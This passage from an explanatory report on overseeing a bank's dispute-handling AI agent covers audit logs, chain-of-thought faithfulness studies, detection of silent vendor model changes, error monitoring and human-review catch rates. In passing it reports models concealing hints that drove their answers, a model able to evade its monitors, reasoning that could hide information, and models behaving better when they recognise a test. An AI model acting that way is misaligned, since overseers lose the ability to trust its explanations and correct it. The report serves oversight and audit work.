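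A hash chain also cannot reveal an event that the software never logged. If the agent pays a refund while the logging service is down, the next record links to the last one written, and every hash is still correct. To find the gap, the auditor needs a count from another system. Each refund in the payment ledger should have a matching log record. Refusals do not appear in the ledger, so the system that receives complaints should number each one before the agent sees it, and each number should match a recorded decision. The vendor's bill is a rougher check, since it usually depends on how much the bank used the model.

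Ren and colleagues give an invented example of the same method, in which an agent believes it holds 3,000 shares but the broker's statement shows 2,800. They also say that a record the agent can rewrite is only the agent's own account, however detailed. Separate software should therefore write the log, and the dispute agent should have no access to it.

### Can the agent's reasoning serve as an explanation?

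Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer. A record of this text is a good explanation of the decision only if the text is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer.

Researchers usually test this by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that favours one option. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the early results. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues found that models followed cues such as an expert's supposed opinion without mentioning them. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

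Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hints at rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. The dispute agent's final answer is the letter to the customer, so the letter would be less likely than the private reasoning to reveal the real reason. These percentages are approximate, since three methods of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart.

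Some evidence also favours explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) examined whether a model's explanation of one answer helps another model predict what the first model will do in similar cases. The explanations helped for every model tested, and for the best ones they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. An explanation can therefore be informative even if it is incomplete. An incident team can use it as a starting point, but it is a poor basis for telling a customer why the bank refused them.

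The newest models may be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI found "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its chain of thought. In its safety overview, OpenAI says that Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mainly when testers instructed it to. OpenAI also says it has seen no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning. Anthropic's own tests, however, found less unfaithful reasoning in its more powerful models.

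Davies and Bearman list three ways in which reasoning can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer first and justify it afterwards, it may need to write the text to compute its answer without describing that computation in the text, or it may hide information in its choice of words. Each needs a different test, and no leading developer publishes results for a full set of these tests. A bank may not receive the raw reasoning, because developers are reluctant to release text that competitors could use to train models.

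The bank can use a controlled replay to test the agent's stated reason for a decision. If the agent refused the kettle claim because of the time limit, changing the date should affect the decision, but making the complaint politer or angrier should not. If tone changes the decision, the stated reason was incomplete.

The bank can write an explanation for the customer from the other fields. Ren and colleagues suggest that every statement in it should cite the record behind it. The bank could write that the charge was made on 18 November, the complaint arrived 106 days later and the agent applied a 90-day limit, and anyone could check each part. This explains how the decision follows from the facts and the rule, but not what happened inside the model. If the bank moves the time limit into ordinary code, the explanation also describes how the system carried out that step.

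### Duties to keep records, and reasons to delete them

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on the company that uses the system. Financial institutions keep these logs with the documents that financial law already requires. The dispute agent probably falls outside the high-risk category, but the six-month minimum would be too short for it anyway. If its logs were kept for only six months, an auditor who sampled the previous year in January would find none from before July.

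In the United States, Regulation Z requires card issuers to keep evidence of compliance with its rules, including those on billing errors, for two years. Securities brokers have stricter duties under Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which requires them to keep many records for three or six years. Since January 2023, a broker may either use write-once storage or keep an audit trail from which it can recreate any record that someone has changed or deleted. A hash chain alone would not satisfy the second option, because it can't recreate a record. The rule doesn't bind a bank's card department, but it is a reasonable model for one.

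Ren and colleagues find that neither the AI Act nor the SEC rule settles whether an agent's instructions, retrieved documents, memory and reasoning count as records that a firm must keep. No supervisory text they reviewed prescribes a format for agents' records. The bank therefore has to decide what to keep and in what format, and privacy law favors keeping less.

European data protection law allows a company to hold only the personal data it needs, and only for as long as it needs them. A complete log of disputes contains much more. One customer may explain that a parcel went missing during a hospital stay, and another may type in a card's security code, which the card industry's standard forbids the bank to store after authorising a payment. The bank can generally refuse a customer's request to erase a record it has a legal duty to keep, but it has weaker grounds to refuse where no law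 clearly requires it to keep the agent's reasoning.

The bank can reduce the conflict by storing personal details separately, under tighter access and shorter time limits, and putting only their hash in the chained record. When the time limit expires, it deletes the details and the chain stays intact. The software should add a long random number to the details before hashing them, and delete that number along with the details. Otherwise someone could recover a card number by hashing every possible one until the hashes match. After the deletion, the bank can no longer reconstruct that decision in full. It also has to stop deleting when a lawsuit or an incident begins.

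Lawyers also object that anyone who sues the bank could use a detailed log as evidence. Legal privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, but it generally doesn't cover records a business keeps in its ordinary work. Sending logs through the legal department doesn't change this. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give customers who were suing it a consultant's report on its 2019 data breach. Capital One had commissioned the report through its lawyers, but the court concluded that the bank would have wanted much the same report for business reasons anyway.

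Legal privilege can also keep evidence from an auditor. If lawyers direct the only investigation of the kettle error, the bank may refuse to show the findings to an outside auditor because doing so could end the privilege. US law lets a bank share privileged material with its supervisors without losing the privilege against others, but this doesn't extend to a private audit firm. The bank can avoid the problem by keeping the factual record, including the list of affected customers, separate from its lawyers' opinion on whether the bank is liable.

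## How does a company notice that a system has changed, when a vendor controls the model?

The bank records every dispute, but nobody reads 10,000 records a month, so even with a complete audit trail the bank could take months to notice that its agent has begun to make more serious errors. If it rents the model, the cause may also lie in the vendor's data centre, which the bank can't inspect. It therefore has to detect changes from the agent's answers and decide in advance how to respond.

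### What can change

| What changes | Who changes it | Example | How the bank can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Vendor | A newer model answers under the same name | Vendor's notices, fixed tests |
| Serving software and hardware | Vendor | A fault sends requests to the wrong servers | Mostly from the answers |
| Instructions | Bank, or the vendor of a ready-made agent | A new line asks for shorter letters | Change log |
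| Tools | Bank and its suppliers | The transaction lookup returns dates in a new format | Change log, failed lookups |
| Documents | Card department | The refund deadline moves from 90 to 120 days | Document versions in the records |
| Users | Nobody in particular | Fraudsters pass around a story that works | Samples of live disputes, complaints |

Vendors sometimes deliberately change a model's behaviour for only some requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it sent requests about some sensitive subjects, such as cybersecurity, to a weaker model and told the user. Another safeguard, which users could not see, made Fable 5 less effective at developing advanced language models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits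 on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic walked the policy back in June after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". A dispute agent would be very unlikely to have triggered the safeguard, but the case shows that a vendor can handle requests differently under the same model name.

### Pinned versions

A bank can reduce unannounced changes by pinning, or requesting a dated copy of a model (a snapshot) instead of a general name. For example, the general name "chat-latest" points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records another change to that model on 24 November 2026. OpenAI recommends other models for production use.

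Pinning a model version only postpones the change. *Clarification needed*, a customer's post on OpenAI's forum, quotes a notice that OpenAI will shut down several snapshots on 10 December 2026, including the August 2025 version of GPT-5, which will have lasted sixteen months. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model and warns customers on cloud platforms to check which dates apply to them. A bank that needs four months to validate a model can't wait for a 60-day notice, so it should always have a replacement under test.

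A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which vendors serve models, for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and asked for a single token, along with the model's numerical scores for the most likely tokens. The scores fluctuate, so they compared averages over 24 samples with averages over the next 24. They flagged 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers. None were at OpenAI, and 34 involved open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers didn't reply and two declined to give details, so most of these changes remain unconfirmed.

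Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large marketplace return such scores. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, they developed a method that needs only the model's text output. They search for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely, so that even at temperature zero the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same answer every time.

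Suppose a bank has five prompts to which the model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and sends each one three times. An unchanged model gives three identical answers to one of these prompts a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³), but to all five only about once in 1,000 checks (0.25⁵), so that result would suggest the model has changed. In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, the researchers found lasting changes at eight. For one of these, the provider's public changelog confirmed that the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model with twice as many parameters. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 a year for an average endpoint in the trial.

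Frequent checks have the same problem as repeated retests, because even an unchanged model will eventually produce an odd result. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) addresses this with e-values, which are running scores of the evidence for a change. If nothing has changed, a score that starts at 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the bank checks.

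These probes can't tell the bank what changed or whether it affects refunds. They are a cheap reason to run a proper test.

### Fixed tests and live disputes

The proper test is a regression test, in which the bank reruns a fixed set of old disputes with agreed answers. Suppose it runs the old and new versions of the agent on the same 600 disputes and they differ on nine. The new version is wrong on eight that the old one got right, and right on one that the old one got wrong. If the versions were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least this bad for the new version would happen only about 2% of the time (10/512). The 591 disputes on which the versions agree don't enter the calculation.

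The bank has to run both versions again. If it chose the disputes because the old version had once got them right, comparing the new version with those earlier results would make the new version look worse by chance alone.

To detect a change in customers, which the fixed disputes can't reveal, the bank can compare the mix of live decisions from month to month. If the agent pays 60% of disputes, refuses 30% and passes 10% to clerks in March, and the April figures are 52%, 36% and 12%, the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) is 8 percentage points. Garcia-Lorite and Merino describe several such distances and caution that they measure the size of a change, not whether it is desirable. The bank can then use the fixed disputes to help find the cause. If the agent still answers them as before, the new disputes are probably different. Otherwise, something in the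 agent has changed.

### What 300 files a month can detect

The mix of decisions can stay the same while the errors increase, so someone still has to read files. Suppose reviewers read 300 randomly chosen disputes a month, which takes 75 hours at 15 minutes each, and the bank raises an alarm if they find at least five serious errors. This sample is too small to show that the agent is within its tolerance, since even a clean month supports only a claim of 1%. Its purpose is to detect deterioration. At a true error rate p, the chance of an alarm is

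P(alarm) = 1 − Σ C(300, k) pᵏ (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 4

where C(300, k) is the number of ways to choose k files from 300.

When the error rate is 0.5%, reviewers find an average of 1.5 errors a month, and the bank has a false alarm in about 2% of months, or once every four or five years. If the rate triples to 1.5%, they find an average of 4.5, and the chance of an alarm is 47% a month. The bank then waits an average of about two months (1/0.47) for an alarm. The agent makes 100 extra errors in each of those months, so about 200 more customers or refunds are affected before anyone acts.

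A smaller deterioration can do more damage because it takes longer to detect. If the error rate only doubles, to 1%, the monthly chance of an alarm is 18% and the average wait for one is more than five months. In that time, the agent makes about 270 extra errors.

The table shows what more reading would buy if the rate triples.

| Files read each month | Alarm at | False alarms | Chance of detection each month | Average extra errors before the alarm |
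|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 at random | 5 errors | 2% of months | 47% | 210 |
| 600 at random | 8 errors | 1% of months | 68% | 150 |
| 1,200 at random | 12 errors | 2% of months | 95% | 110 |
| 300 from the riskiest fifth | 12 errors | 2% of months | 95% | 110 |

The last row assumes that the bank knows where errors tend to occur. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 disputes, such as those in foreign currencies, contain 80% of the serious errors. The serious error rate in this group is 2% in normal months and 6% if errors triple, so checking 300 of these disputes is as informative as checking 1,200 drawn at random from all 10,000.

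But nobody reads the other 8,000 files, so this alarm would never detect a fault that added 100 errors a month there. As a compromise, the bank could read 200 risky files and 100 others, with alarms set at nine errors in the first group and two in the second. It would then detect the general tripling in about 85% of months and the fault among ordinary disputes in about 40%, with false alarms in about 3%.

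Even with perfect detection, the bank would accumulate 100 extra errors if it counted only at the end of the month. If it spreads the reading over the month and raises the alarm at the fifth error, it can respond sooner at no extra cost. If the bank uses an automated grader, it should also rerun the grader on files with agreed verdicts, because a change in the grader's model can look like a change in the agent.

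### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

In August and September 2025, three infrastructure faults made Claude's answers worse, as Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains in unusual detail.

| Fault | Effect | Dates | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs and got worse answers | 5 August until a fix on 4 September, with the rollout continuing after that | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
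| Misconfigured servers | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | 25 August to 2 September | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler bug | The software sometimes dropped the likeliest next token | Late August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 |

The routing error got much worse on 29 August, when engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic between servers. Routing was also "sticky", so once a request reached the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages tended to go there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one misrouted message, and some had many.

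The compiler bug had existed for months. A workaround that engineers added in December 2024 for a related fault had also hidden this one. They removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. After that, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic gives several reasons why its own checks missed these faults. Its evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the scores didn't reflect what users were reporting. Each fault also had different symptoms on different platforms, which made the reports look like random variation. When complaints spiked on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change.

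Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. They limit when its engineers may read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the faulty answers. A bank would want its vendor to have such limits, but they mean that the bank may hold the only usable evidence of a fault. The bank should be ready to send the vendor examples with customers' details removed.

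Anthropic closed the incident on its status page (*Model output quality*, 2025) on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began. It promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

Pinning the model version would not have protected the dispute agent, because the version did not change. Monthly file reviews would not have helped much either. If a misrouted request had a 5% chance of a serious error instead of 0.5%, misrouting 0.8% of requests would have raised the agent's overall rate of serious errors to only 0.54%. Even if 16% had been misrouted for a whole month, the rate would have been 1.2%, and the bank would have had about a 30% chance of an alarm. The choice of platform mattered more. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The bank should therefore log which platform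 handled each request.

### Later investigations

In October 2025, OpenAI published an investigation into similar complaints about its programming agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users were also connecting more tools, and more of their sessions ran so long that the software had to summarise the conversation and start again, which made the model less accurate. Complaints are therefore a useful signal but a poor measure of how much a model has changed.

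In spring 2026 the model was again not at fault when Claude Code got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes to the software around it:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. It reversed this on 7 April after users objected.
- On 26 March, it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the deletion then repeated at every turn, and Claude became forgetful. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test had all missed the bug, which engineers fixed on 10 April.
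- On 16 April, it told the model to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Customers who called the model directly and wrote their own software around it were unaffected. A bank that does this avoids such mistakes by the vendor but can make the same ones itself. For instance, if the dispute agent's test cases all finish in a single session, they won't show what happens when a customer replies the next day.

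### Which changes require revalidation

Before a change arrives, the bank should decide how much testing it will need, because a manager who wants the change will be inclined to call it minor.

| Change | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| New model, new tool that moves money, higher refund limit, new type of dispute | Validates the agent again before use |
| Reworded instructions, new refund rules, new document search | Runs the regression test, then reads extra files for a month |
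| New telephone number in the refusal letter | Records the change |
| Unannounced change that a probe or alarm reveals | Runs the regression test the same day and reviews decisions since the last good result |

Anthropic's 100-word limit is a reason to treat changes to instructions as more than changes in wording. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and tests each line's effect by removing it.

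Small changes can also add up. If ten successive updates each raise the agent's error rate by 0.05 percentage points, no single comparison will show much, but an agent that started at 0.2% will have reached 0.7%. The bank should compare each new version with the last one it fully validated, as well as with the one it replaces.

When many agents share components, the bank also needs to know which agents use which components. Hsu and colleagues want platforms to map these dependencies, so that an update to one tool triggers retesting only of the agents that rely on it. A Profile also expires on a fixed date, which prompts retesting even if nobody has noticed a change, but this means retesting regularly when nothing has changed.

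### What a vendor's evidence shows

Vendors can offer a customer a good deal of paper, but little of it concerns the customer's own deployment.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it shows about the dispute agent |
|---|---|---|
| System card | How the developer tested the model before release, and what it found | Which weaknesses to test for, but no error rate for refunds |
| Security report or management-system certificate | An outside auditor checked the vendor's controls or procedures | Some assurance about customers' data, none about decisions |
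| Notice of changes | Announced updates and retirement dates | When to retest, if the vendor announces the change |
| Audit rights | The bank may inspect some of the vendor's records | Possibly whether a fault reached its requests |
| Outside evaluators' reports | Specialists examined the developer's models or safety practices | Whether the underlying model has tendencies that the bank should test for |
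| Disclosures under state law | The developer's safety plans and gravest incidents | Almost nothing |

System cards are worth reading carefully. Fable 5's hidden safeguard appeared in its system card but not in the launch announcement, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*. But a card describes the model at its release, so it can't cover a routing fault that occurs three months later.

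SOC 2, a common type of security report, can cover up to five subjects, and the bank should check which ones its vendor chose. The security and availability sections provide little evidence about whether answers are correct. Processing integrity, which concerns complete and accurate processing, is more relevant, but it covers the vendor's service, not the bank's refund rules.

Since autumn 2026, staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, have worked inside Anthropic, and assessors from outside organisations have worked inside OpenAI. They can examine material that no customer sees. If they reported that a model behaved better when it recognised a test, the bank would have good reason to doubt its own test results. But they don't test the model with the bank's instructions, documents or customers, so they can't say how often its agent wrongly refuses a refund.

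California's law on advanced AI and similar laws in New York and Illinois mainly concern catastrophic harm. They require developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but a fault that made an agent refuse valid refunds would not normally count as a critical incident.

The bank could learn the most from audit rights, depending on the contract. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to obtain rights of access, inspection and audit when a technology supplier supports a critical or important function. Elsewhere a bank has to negotiate them. It would gain most from a right to know, after a fault, which of its requests were affected. Vendors can at least sometimes identify these requests. For example, OpenAI's Codex team built tools that trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that handled it.

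The bank still needs its own measurements. The Federal Reserve accepts that vendors may withhold their code, data and methods, but considers it sound practice for a bank to monitor whether a vendor's model stays accurate and fit for purpose. Its guidance excludes generative AI, but the reasoning applies at least as well to a model that the vendor can change overnight.

### When many firms depend on one model

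The same guidance advises banks to assess model risk in aggregate, including anything that could affect several models at once. A bank might run its dispute agent, customer chatbot and fraud reports on one vendor's model, and all three could get worse on the same day. Hsu and colleagues note that a fault in a shared platform, such as a login template that grants too much access, can affect every agent built on it without appearing in any single agent's Profile.

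Outages show that separate services can depend on the same systems. On 25 July 2026, a single configuration update disrupted ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's API for about 50 minutes and then for another half hour (OpenAI, 2026). A second vendor is a good backup only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the first. On 3 September, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages within about three hours, according to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026). Shared cloud and network suppliers may have been the cause, according to the blog, but none of the companies gave a clear explanation, and users leaving one service may have overloaded the next. A bank can ask both vendors which suppliers they use. It also has to validate its agent on the backup model before an outage.

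A fault that leaves the service running may be more harmful than one that stops it, because customers keep receiving wrong decisions. Suppose 20 banks each run a dispute agent that has a 1% chance of deteriorating in any month. It is almost impossible for all 20 to deteriorate at once if they use unrelated models, but this happens in 1% of months if they share a model and the fault lies in it. A tripled error rate would then raise the banks' combined errors from 1,000 to 3,000 a month.

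A fault that affects many banks is easier to detect if they combine their results. A bank that reads 300 files a month has an 18% chance of noticing in a given month that its rate of serious errors has doubled. Twenty such banks read 6,000 files and would normally find about 30 serious errors. If the rate doubled, they would find about 60, and an alarm set at 43 would detect the change in about 99% of months, with no more false alarms than one bank has alone. The vendor can't do this calculation from its own data because it doesn't know which refunds were wrong. The banks would have to share their error counts, directly or through a supervisor, and define a serious error the same way.

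## Does human review work as a control?

Monitoring reveals a rise in serious errors only after the agent has made them. To stop individual errors, companies usually promise that a person will check the agent's work. How well that check works depends on whether the reviewer can act in time and how many errors they notice.

### Approval and supervision

"A human is in the loop" can describe two different controls. In the first, which the OCC's November framework calls human-in-the-loop, a person must approve each action before the agent takes it. In the second, called human-on-the-loop, the agent acts while a person supervises and can step in. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the supervisor needs both the authority and the practical ability to intervene.

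The dispute agent took 24 seconds to refuse the kettle claim, too little time for a supervisor to stop it. A supervisor could have limited the damage by noticing a run of bad refusals and switching the agent off. An approver could have prevented the refusal, but only by noticing that the agent had used an outdated rule.

Supervision also requires a working kill switch. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) asked 230 US banking professionals where their institution was least prepared for an AI incident. About 34% chose kill-switch protocols and 38% chose regulatory reporting. American Banker's headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, overstates this, because respondents named their weakest area and did not say they lacked a switch.

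Human review is a popular control for AI risk, partly because nobody can list everything an agent might do wrong, and a person might notice problems that no one listed. It is also easy to write into a policy, and it lets the company name a person responsible for each decision. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether anyone can do it at every decision.

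### How many errors people catch

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a job leaves its operator out of practice and least prepared to step in when the automation fails. Aviation researchers later described automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

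Programmers do little better when reviewing code written by AI agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short tasks each and an agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code had a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. Although the researchers warned them that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's assurance that the work looked fine is therefore poor evidence for an auditor.

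More skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference to the share fixed.

People who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair, so the gap doesn't prove that slower reading catches more defects. The evidence on time pressure is mostly self-reported. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described giving up on reviewing agents' work because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

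Alertness also fades quickly. Participants in the programming experiment fixed half of the hidden defects that immediately followed a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. These are small numbers, but the gap would be much longer for a bank's reviewers, who would see about 200 sound decisions between serious errors.

Rarity itself makes people miss a larger share of what they are looking for. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of them. Taking the majority verdict of seven students raised the miss rate further, because most of them tended to make the same mistake. This task involved no AI, and none of these experiments tested errors as rare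 as the dispute agent's 0.5%.

Better explanations may not make reviewers more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues at Microsoft Research designed a display that set out a web-browsing agent's assumptions and the requirements of its task (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). The 12 people who tried it found errors faster, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in medical studies, explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

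Reviewers can also notice an error without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, but they revised their own ratings only slightly more often when the AI was wrong (21%) than when it was right (17%).

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises much of this research for using artificial tasks and indirect measures. The exact percentages may not apply to a bank, and a clerk who knows the refund rules well may outperform a student looking at blood cells. But these studies offer little support for a bank's assumption that its reviewers catch nearly everything.

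### Approval in daily use

Field data come mostly from programming agents, which ask permission before they run commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they don't approve everything by reflex. They may reject plans more often because a plan gives them more to disagree with.

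Anthropic also paid for a test with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A clerk who spent two minutes on each dispute would reach 50 in under two hours. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most requests with an automated check. The testers were also not working on real projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

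Many users stop reviewing. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, some of which were also among those 80, the permission request showed a command but not its effect on the files, so the user could not make an informed choice.

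Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reported in June that bank leaders feared workers would miss the mistakes of models that are usually right. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 34% of respondents named automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety framework, and 27% named misaligned incentives. The two can reinforce each other. For example, clerks who are paid by the number of disputes they close lose money if they take time to read carefully.

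### What the catch rate is worth

Suppose the bank makes a clerk approve every decision before the dispute agent acts. At a serious-error rate of 0.5%, the clerk meets one serious error in 200 cases. At 15 minutes a file, that is one in 50 hours of reading. The error rate that remains after review is

remaining rate = original rate × (1 − catch rate)

If the clerks catch 80% of serious errors, the remaining rate is 0.1%, or 10 errors a month. If they catch 30%, it is 0.35%, or 35 a month. Both reviews could follow the same written procedure and produce the same record of 10,000 signatures, so the bank needs to know its clerks' catch rate to tell how much their review reduces errors.

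### Planting known errors

The bank can measure the catch rate by slipping known errors into the clerks' queue and counting how many they stop. For example, it could plant a copy of an old dispute in which the agent proposes a refusal under the expired 90-day limit. Hsu and colleagues recommend such tests where an agent's autonomy tier depends on human approval. They also want software to block the planted action if the reviewer approves it.

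To estimate a catch rate c to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the bank needs about

n = c(1 − c) × (1.96 / d)²

planted cases. For a catch rate near 80% and a margin of 10 percentage points, that is 0.8 × 0.2 × 19.6² ≈ 62. If the clerks catch 50 of 62, the catch rate is probably between 69% and 89%, which puts the remaining error rate between about 0.06% and 0.15%. To find 62 real serious errors instead, someone would have to establish the right answer in about 12,400 disputes. The 62 cases measure the team as a whole. Measuring each clerk this precisely would take about 62 cases per clerk.

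Planting 62 errors in a month would also raise the number of serious errors in the clerks' queue from 50 to 112, and people miss less when there is more to find. Epping and colleagues tested this with 290 people on a medical labelling app, who received feedback only on images with known answers. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells in those images from 20% to 50%, participants also missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images, where the share stayed at 20%, but they raised more false alarms. Planted errors with feedback may therefore improve review, but the bank can't assume that the measured catch rate will last once it stops planting them.

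A more serious objection is that planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), 12 language models reviewed chip-design code and missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones in the same designs. A planted bug often changed a single visible symbol, while the real ones were in code that looked right. If the bank's clerks also missed real errors three times as often as planted ones, catching 80% of planted errors would mean catching only about 40% of real ones, and the remaining error rate would be 0.3%. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), the first errors planted in psychology papers were also too easy for AI reviewers. Deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure, produced harder ones. Both studies tested AI reviewers, so the size of the gap for people is unknown.

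The bank can make its planted cases more realistic by removing a document from some files and by reusing the agent's own confirmed errors, ideally ones that a clerk approved and a customer later reported. These still leave out errors that nobody has noticed, so a high catch rate on planted cases probably overstates the share of real errors that clerks catch. A low catch rate is harder to dismiss, especially if the planted errors were obvious.

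### Signs of empty approval

Approval logs provide cheaper evidence between planted tests. Each measure can mislead, and reviewers who know about it can game it.

| Measure | Possible sign of empty approval | Innocent explanation | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per decision | Clerks approve in 20 seconds, or spend no longer on complicated files | The file was simple | Leave the file open before approving |
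| Overturn rate | It falls during a shift | The afternoon's files had fewer errors | Overturn a few harmless decisions |
| Agreement with a second reviewer | The second reviewer finds errors that the first approved | The refund rules are unclear | Confer, or both approve everything |
| Planted errors caught | Clerks catch few, or fewer each month | The planted cases were harder than real ones | Learn to recognise them and warn colleagues |

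The overturn rate is the easiest measure to misread. If the clerks catch 80% of the dispute agent's serious errors and object to nothing else, they overturn 0.4% of decisions. An approval rate of 99.6% would then indicate good review, so the 97% approval rate in Claude Code doesn't by itself show that its users are careless. A manager who required clerks to overturn 5% of decisions would get 500 overturns a month, at least 450 of them on decisions without a serious error.

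Agreement between reviewers has a similar flaw, because two clerks who approve everything always agree. The second reviewer should therefore decide without seeing the first verdict, and the bank should look mainly at the files in which either reviewer found an error. Some disagreement is normal even among careful people. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers who judged the risk of 125 agent actions reached a κ (agreement corrected for chance) of only 0.52.

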